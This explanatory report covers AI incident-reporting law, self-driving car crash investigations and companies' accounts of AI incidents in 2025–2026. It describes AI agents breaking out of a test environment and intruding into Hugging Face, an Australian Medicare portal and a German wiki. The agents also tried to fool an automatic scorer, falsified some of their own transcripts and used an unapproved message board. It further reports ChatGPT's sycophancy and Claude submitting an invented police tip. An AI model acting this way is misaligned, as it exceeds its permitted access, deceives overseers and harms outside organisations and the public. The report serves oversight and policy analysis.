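California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the breach caused none of the harms they cover. Those range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

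The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all these conditions. The agents got past their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, which could be deception or just an attempt to finish the task by any available means. The test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it is hard to show that one intrusion with limited damage made a catastrophe materially more likely.

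More generally, they object that a developer can't apply this definition until it has investigated. An investigator often can't tell whether an agent meant to deceive anyone until the end of the investigation, if at all, and reasoning traces are weak evidence of intent. If a law requires a report only when there was deception, the company can postpone reporting for as long as that question stays open.

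California state senator Scott Wiener called SB 53's failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the harms that also trigger Article 73, and Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of them. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, add cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a five-day deadline for this type of event. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was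 reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A separate argument is that the Act doesn't cover testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have raised the Act's research exemption. One version, in the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That fits poorly with a company testing models it may sell. Another provision fits better because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company even though OpenAI never intended a real-world test.

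The exemption is most plausible for a model that only its developer uses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff used. If the Act doesn't apply to such models, the EU's reporting duty would not cover some of the most capable systems. However, act legal reads the code as covering a model's entire lifecycle, including before release.

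On balance, the code that OpenAI had signed required it to report the breach. It is doubtful that the Act alone did, and California law probably did not. Because OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, nobody has had to decide the legal question. The office found the company's voluntary documents insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as summarised by Constantin. Anthropic received a similar request about its own agents.

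OpenAI seems to have read the duty more narrowly in other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report after independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. It can be hard for outsiders to establish whether a report exists. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed nothing, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says that it did.

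### Should companies have to report near misses?

The main proposal for wider reporting is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research institute GovAI. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

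It also recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This is its easiest proposal to defend. A company can decide in October whether an event in May was serious, but only if the evidence still exists. Storing inputs and versions costs much less than investigating every near miss, and it doesn't send the regulator more reports than it can handle. The hard parts are choosing which data to keep and protecting any personal information in it.

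GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law doesn't currently require. According to its brief, the limited, voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but their scope left important questions open. An outside investigator would have less reason to protect the company, but would be no more likely to find a cause if the logs were gone. The other recommendations include better ways to trace an agent to its developer, checks that developers carry out their planned fixes, and legal protections for early reporting, on a trial basis.

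One argument for narrower thresholds is that regulators can read only so many reports. The European Commission says its focus on serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action from them. Broad reporting duties also take staff away from containment in the first days of an incident. A company that must report everything its tests uncover may decide to test less. Arnold and Llerena favour wider reporting but acknowledge that a company gains by doing fewer risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

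The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million medical device reports a year, including reports of malfunctions that harmed nobody. This suggests that mandatory near-miss reporting is workable, but it produces too many reports to investigate individually, so the FDA lets manufacturers combine many malfunction reports into quarterly summaries.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar trade-off for AI, in which many kinds of incident could require a simple report but fewer should require a demanding one. Companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterwards, or report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a more cautious proposal, which would require companies to report deaths and other grave events but let them choose whether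 to report near misses. But voluntary reporting depends on the companies with the most to hide, and Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

Mandatory periodic reports of near misses are the better option, provided that staff can observe the trigger on the first day. An agent entering an outside system without permission meets that test, unlike an agent deceiving its developer. For consumer products, the device rule offers a workable filter, which is whether the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The pharmacy would then report a double dose that a pharmacist caught at the counter, but not a chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours.

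## Investigations of accidents involving self-driving cars

A regulator investigating an accident can obtain far more information than a report form contains. The fullest outside investigations of AI product accidents concern self-driving cars. These vehicles record their sensor data and their software's planned actions, and US investigators can demand those recordings along with the company's internal documents.

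Two US federal agencies investigate accidents involving self-driving cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes, but doesn't assign blame. The law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, looks for defects that require a recall. A company that doesn't fully answer NHTSA's questions risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo.

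### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the data from the whole trip, and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses it to reconstruct how the software interpreted the woman's movements.

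| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
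| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

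The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman within the software's braking limit, and the software was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alert and hit her at 39 mph.

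With a log of only the last second and a half, investigators would have had reason to think that the car detected the pedestrian too late. The longer log gave them reason to recommend that the software keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber made that change and several others, then simulated the crash with the new software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because it tested all the changes together, the result doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

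The car's video was less reliable than its other data. On the recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that the operator had little time to react. But when police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in similar dark clothes holding a bicycle four nights later, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

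The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

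### Why Uber's car had so few safeguards

The Volvo that Uber had converted came with automatic emergency braking, but the unit that should have recorded this system's actions held no data about them because the system was off. Uber and Volvo explained that its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's radar and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

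After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo to resolve the conflicting commands, so that both systems could run together. A decision log from before the crash would have shown whether anyone at Uber had considered this option and, if so, why they rejected it.

Uber had also stopped putting two people in each test car about five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that the new tablet had simplified the second person's work, and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. This left one person to watch the road and make notes, with no colleague to notice if she looked at her phone.

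The inward-facing cameras could have partly made up for this, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It couldn't show how often it had checked, because it recorded only the checks that found an infraction. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. A company that wants to prove it supervises its staff should also record the checks that find nothing.

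The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. With only the car's data, investigators could have blamed the software and the operator but would have learned little about Uber's choices.

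### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side collision and pulled the car forward.

It took much longer to establish why regulators heard so little about the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which lets readers compare, almost hour by hour, what people inside the company knew with what they told outsiders.

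| Time on 3 October | Inside Cruise | What outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| 00:53 | The communications team doesn't know about the dragging | A press release that doesn't mention it |
| 02:14 | The full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets an alert | |
| 03:45 | An engineering director infers the dragging from remote-assistance data and posts it in a channel with 77 members | |
| 06:00 | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses it | |
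| 06:28 | Staff receive a link to the full video | |
| 06:45 | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the public statement | Reporters continue to hear that the car stopped immediately |
| 09:05 | Another team prepares to brief NHTSA | The mayor's office sees the video over a poor connection; nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
| 10:30 | | NHTSA gets a similar briefing, also with connection problems |
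| 12:40 | Engineers present their analysis; leaders decide against grounding the fleet | |
| 18:05 | Crisis managers learn that the emergency response is over | |

The statement that the car had stopped immediately came from a draft that staff wrote at 00:16, when they didn't know about the dragging. By morning the communications team knew it was wrong, but they kept giving it to reporters that day and didn't delete it from their notes until 13 October. Checking each message against the latest facts would have caught the error on the first morning.

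Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and wait for questions. Notes from its preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a company lawyer saw the car's dragging of the pedestrian as the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had an answer ready in case it came up. Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved after the impact and whether Cruise's system could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. At the meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging.

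Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Some evidence supports this view. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that day. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, and didn't interview the regulators. NHTSA had already asked about the car's behaviour after the impact, so Cruise had little excuse for waiting to be asked again, whatever its intent.

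Even with unlimited access, the lawyers could not determine which version of the video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A one-line note in the communications file of which video was shown, and how much of it the audience saw, would have settled this. The lawyers also knew that more than 100 employees had opened the incident database, which held photographs of a trail of blood on the road, but not who had looked at those photographs. Cruise had a written procedure for major incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it involved too much manual work.

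Cruise's early written account, like its briefings, did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The company told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 staff, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

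By January 2024, the Justice Department and the US securities regulator were investigating Cruise, according to IoT World Today. Later that year, Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA, a binding settlement that placed it under closer supervision. Prosecutors also agreed to drop a charge over its written report to NHTSA, which had left out the dragging, if the company kept to the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise's car had not caused the first collision, and most of these penalties were for what the company said afterwards.

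### Waymo and the school buses

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report showed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. There was no crash, so NHTSA's crash-reporting rule did not apply. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo itself notified the agency after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

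NHTSA's letter of December 2025 demanded material for most parts of an incident record.

| Part of the record | What NHTSA demanded for the school-bus incidents |
|---|---|
| Event facts | Software version, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and video from at least 30 seconds before it, shown alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users |
| Decisions | An explanation of the software's choices, recordings of any remote assistance, and all related internal analyses, including drafts |
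| Containment | Whether Waymo grounded any cars or restricted where they drove, and why |
| Recovery | What Waymo did before returning a car or system to service |
| Communications | Complaints, citations and letters from school districts and police |
| Corrective action | Every relevant software change since March 2020, with its date and reason |

Video of a crash had to continue until the car reached its final resting position, or for at least 30 seconds after impact if it never came to a stable stop. A recording that met this requirement would have included the dragging in San Francisco.

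A week after the letter, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars were already designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

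The recall report also gives dates for the main decisions. The first known event was on 22 September. A safety committee approved an urgent software fix on 30 October, Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and a separate safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. These dates help readers judge how fast Waymo acted, but the report doesn't mention any options the company rejected, such as keeping the cars away from school buses until the fix was ready.

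Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so. A district spokesperson said that Waymo refused, and that it received its 20th citation after announcing the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

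Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour covered by the recall, the last of them on 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, they would leave out eight of the Austin district's 20 citations. Some of those eight may have had a different cause, which the recall wouldn't fix.

A remote worker's answer contributed to a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly for the bus, then sent the worker, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

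The question and answer are valuable evidence because video of the street would show only a car that stopped and then drove on. An investigator with only the video might have assumed that the August fault had returned. The answer shows that a person made a mistake. To find out why, investigators need to know what the worker could see, how much time there was to answer, and what training the worker had received.

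NHTSA opened a second inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A citation depends on someone seeing and reporting the violation, so the car's own data would be better evidence that the problem has gone. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause. When it opened its investigation, the vehicle safety specialist Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

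### How far these cases apply to other AI products

In all three cases, the vehicle's data explained what the car did, while the company's documents, messages and interviews explained what the organisation did.

| Case | Explained by the vehicle's data | Explained by company records and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Why the software failed to predict the woman's path and braked too late | Why the factory brakes were off, why the operator was alone, and why nobody noticed her using a phone |
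| Cruise, 2023 | How the car moved after the impact | Who knew about the dragging, and why they didn't describe it to regulators |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Why cars drove on after stopping for a bus | When the company's committees approved the fix and the recall |

The division between vehicle data and company evidence isn't perfect. Uber's inward-facing camera was part of the vehicle, but its recordings revealed weak supervision. Investigators also needed Uber to explain why the software had delayed braking. Sensor data could not, however, have shown what Cruise's leaders discussed at 06:45.

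These are only three cases, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* is a short list. Investigators also tend to choose severe or widely publicised events. The cases therefore show how much a determined investigator can learn, but they don't tell us how good a typical company's incident records are.

Few AI products record as much as self-driving cars. Uber's car had a laser scanner, eight radars and 11 cameras for driving, as well as separate cameras that monitored the operator and the road. Investigators could check Uber's data against Volvo's own recorders. The software also stored its interpretation of the scene in categories that people can read, such as "bicycle", which is stronger evidence than a language model's reasoning trace.

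The record of what a company knew and did is easier to reproduce for other AI products, since a pharmacy with a faulty chatbot has meetings, messages and managers, like Cruise. Few companies could afford to have lawyers read 205,000 documents to find out who knew what on a single morning, but keeping a decision log during an incident would cost far less.

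## Companies' own reports of AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

For most AI products, the fullest public account of an incident is the one the company chooses to publish, because no independent investigator collects the evidence. Two prominent reports from 2025 are about products that had started giving bad answers, while most of those from 2026 are about agents that entered other organisations' systems.

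It helps to distinguish when an incident happened, when the company detected it, when the people affected learned of it, and when the public did. Even an impressive technical account from a company can omit some of these dates.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

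Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy over the weekend and posted screenshots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem that Sunday and announced a rollback two days later, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. OpenAI had already begun restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April.

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly listed promises, such as better training methods, stronger guardrails and more testing by users. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which described how OpenAI builds and tests its updates and reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

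The second post is more useful because it describes a decision and the evidence against it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model's scores looked good, a small group of trial users liked it, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It didn't say who decided or how many testers had doubts.

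OpenAI was less sure of the cause, but suspected a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test scores are good. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the explanation. After the rollback, users could no longer query the faulty version, so their screenshots were the only independent evidence left.

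### Three faults in Claude

Claude's users noticed a problem before its developer did. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that complaints about worse answers began in early August 2025 but were hard to tell from the usual complaints. When they persisted, the company opened an investigation in late August and found three faults in the systems that run the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software sometimes picked poorer responses than it should have.

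The first fault began on 5 August and affected less than 1% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers share traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Complaints jumped, but engineers didn't connect them with the routine change. The other two faults had also started by then. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, so users saw different symptoms at different times.

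Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service and to develop better tools for investigating complaints while protecting privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that readers of the post-mortem highlighted the difficulty of serving one model on three hardware platforms.

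Anthropic's status page shows, as its post-mortem doesn't, that the company announced a fix before it knew how far the fault reached. By 9 September, the page listed two faults as resolved, the second of which had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, according to Willison (2025). On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. Readers can see this sequence only because each notice kept its original time.

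Customers' complaints were the best alarm for both faulty products.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its staff used could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the events to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals that the company missed or didn't act on.

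| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | Traces it to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents have taken control of it | Takes the service offline, keeps its storage, revokes the agents' credentials |
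| 7 July | | Resumes the tests after repairs |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Stops the test |

The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC). OpenAI describes the restart without naming an approver or mentioning a test of the repairs. A proper recovery entry would have included both, and a test might have shown that the agents could still reach the internet.

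The advice of 27 June is the most important decision in the report, but OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for it, the alternatives or the rank of the person who gave it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen agents using it in May. Cruise had a similar problem in 2023, when news of the dragging took hours to reach the company's leaders.

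The event table also shows how long the final response took. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI then widened containment over ten days. It had recorded all work with the research model's family as shut down by 23 July, but found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July.

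### What two accounts of the breach reveal

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion that week, stopped it and told law enforcement. The company could work out what the attacker had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it couldn't tell who the attacker was. It knew it was dealing with AI agents and thought that someone was running either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open model.

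OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and knew what task they were working on, but didn't know that they had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its staff found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while dealing with the break-in, and had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this exchange as his favourite detail.

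OpenAI's first statement suggested that the company had discovered the attack on Hugging Face's servers itself. On 21 July, directly after describing that attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI. OpenAI's August report is consistent with this, as it says that on 19 July nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

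The two companies also differ on the damage. Hugging Face listed internal datasets and several credentials, and said its assessment wasn't finished. OpenAI added that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The difference doesn't imply that either company hid anything, since Hugging Face wrote within days and OpenAI after more than a month. An insurer or customer who read only the 16 July disclosure would still have underestimated the loss.

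Both companies edited their accounts as they learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this is not a failure as long as the corrections are dated, because the dates preserve a record of what the company knew at each point. OpenAI's July statement does this well. The company added its updates of 28 and 29 July above the original text, so readers can still compare them with the awkward sentence about internal discovery.

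### A third account, from outside researchers

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

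OpenAI said in its July statement that the models were after the test's solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. The motive matters for the corrective action, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that have an impossible task and are looking for any way to pass.

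METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale and on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read them. Even a company acting in good faith may therefore publish an account based partly on false entries, which is a practical reason to keep a separate log that the agent can't alter.

The arrangement had limits, and METR is unusually frank about them:

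- OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. METR looked almost entirely at the last week of it.
- OpenAI's own response and its planned repairs were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred.
- The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
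- METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editorial choices.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes a removal. The researchers checked what the agents did and why, but nobody asked them to check what the staff did. Fortune (2026) counts 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in METR's. OpenAI is the only source in either report for its decision of 27 June.

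According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces with sensitive parts removed. Other researchers could have used the traces to test METR's interpretation of the motive, though attackers might also have learned some new methods from them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

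The public knows the later dates because a senator asked for the documents. The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge, at 2:42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

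Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives a slightly different delay of 84 days, which is the number of days from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. A record of an incident that crosses time zones should include the time zone used for its dates.

OpenAI isn't responsible for all of the delay after that. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A communications file that records only "Services Australia notified, 10 September" would be accurate but would omit that nobody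 with authority knew for more than a week.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been affected. Kobie (2026) writes in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay.

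The documents also confirm Prime Minister Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to an internal server. On 24 September, Novaknown pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this, and treated the claim with caution. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia by email that the model could "create and read back a small test file on the server". OpenAI left this out of its published account, perhaps because a small test file seemed too trivial to mention. Writing to a government server is more serious than reading from one, however, and the omission gave readers good reason to doubt Albanese's correct statement.

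### Incidents that outsiders disclosed first

OpenAI has acknowledged a series of other cases, though not always at a time it chose. On 28 July, an executive of the cloud company Modal told Reuters that the agents had also hacked a Modal customer, which Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) confirmed. OpenAI updated its own statement the same day to say that its models had used four accounts on four outside services, which it didn't name.

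When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't address the accusation about executives. In its statement, OpenAI described the episode as misalignment but didn't say when it had found out.

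On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first report on its agents, Anthropic published its own first report, which said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promises an in-depth analysis of both sets of events.

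The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a second, much larger search. It concludes that companies run models without safeguards in places they control less well than anyone had assumed. Anthropic now sets requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards.

A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office repeats a question that Anthropic hadn't answered, which was whether anyone at the company or its partner, Irregular, noticed strange activity in the test environments before 23 July. It also asks whether anyone had kept network logs and who was responsible for reading them. Reviewing 141,000 runs after the fact can show what the models did, but not whether a person saw a warning earlier and didn't act on it.

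### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

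The tip did little practical damage because a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives (Associated Press, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

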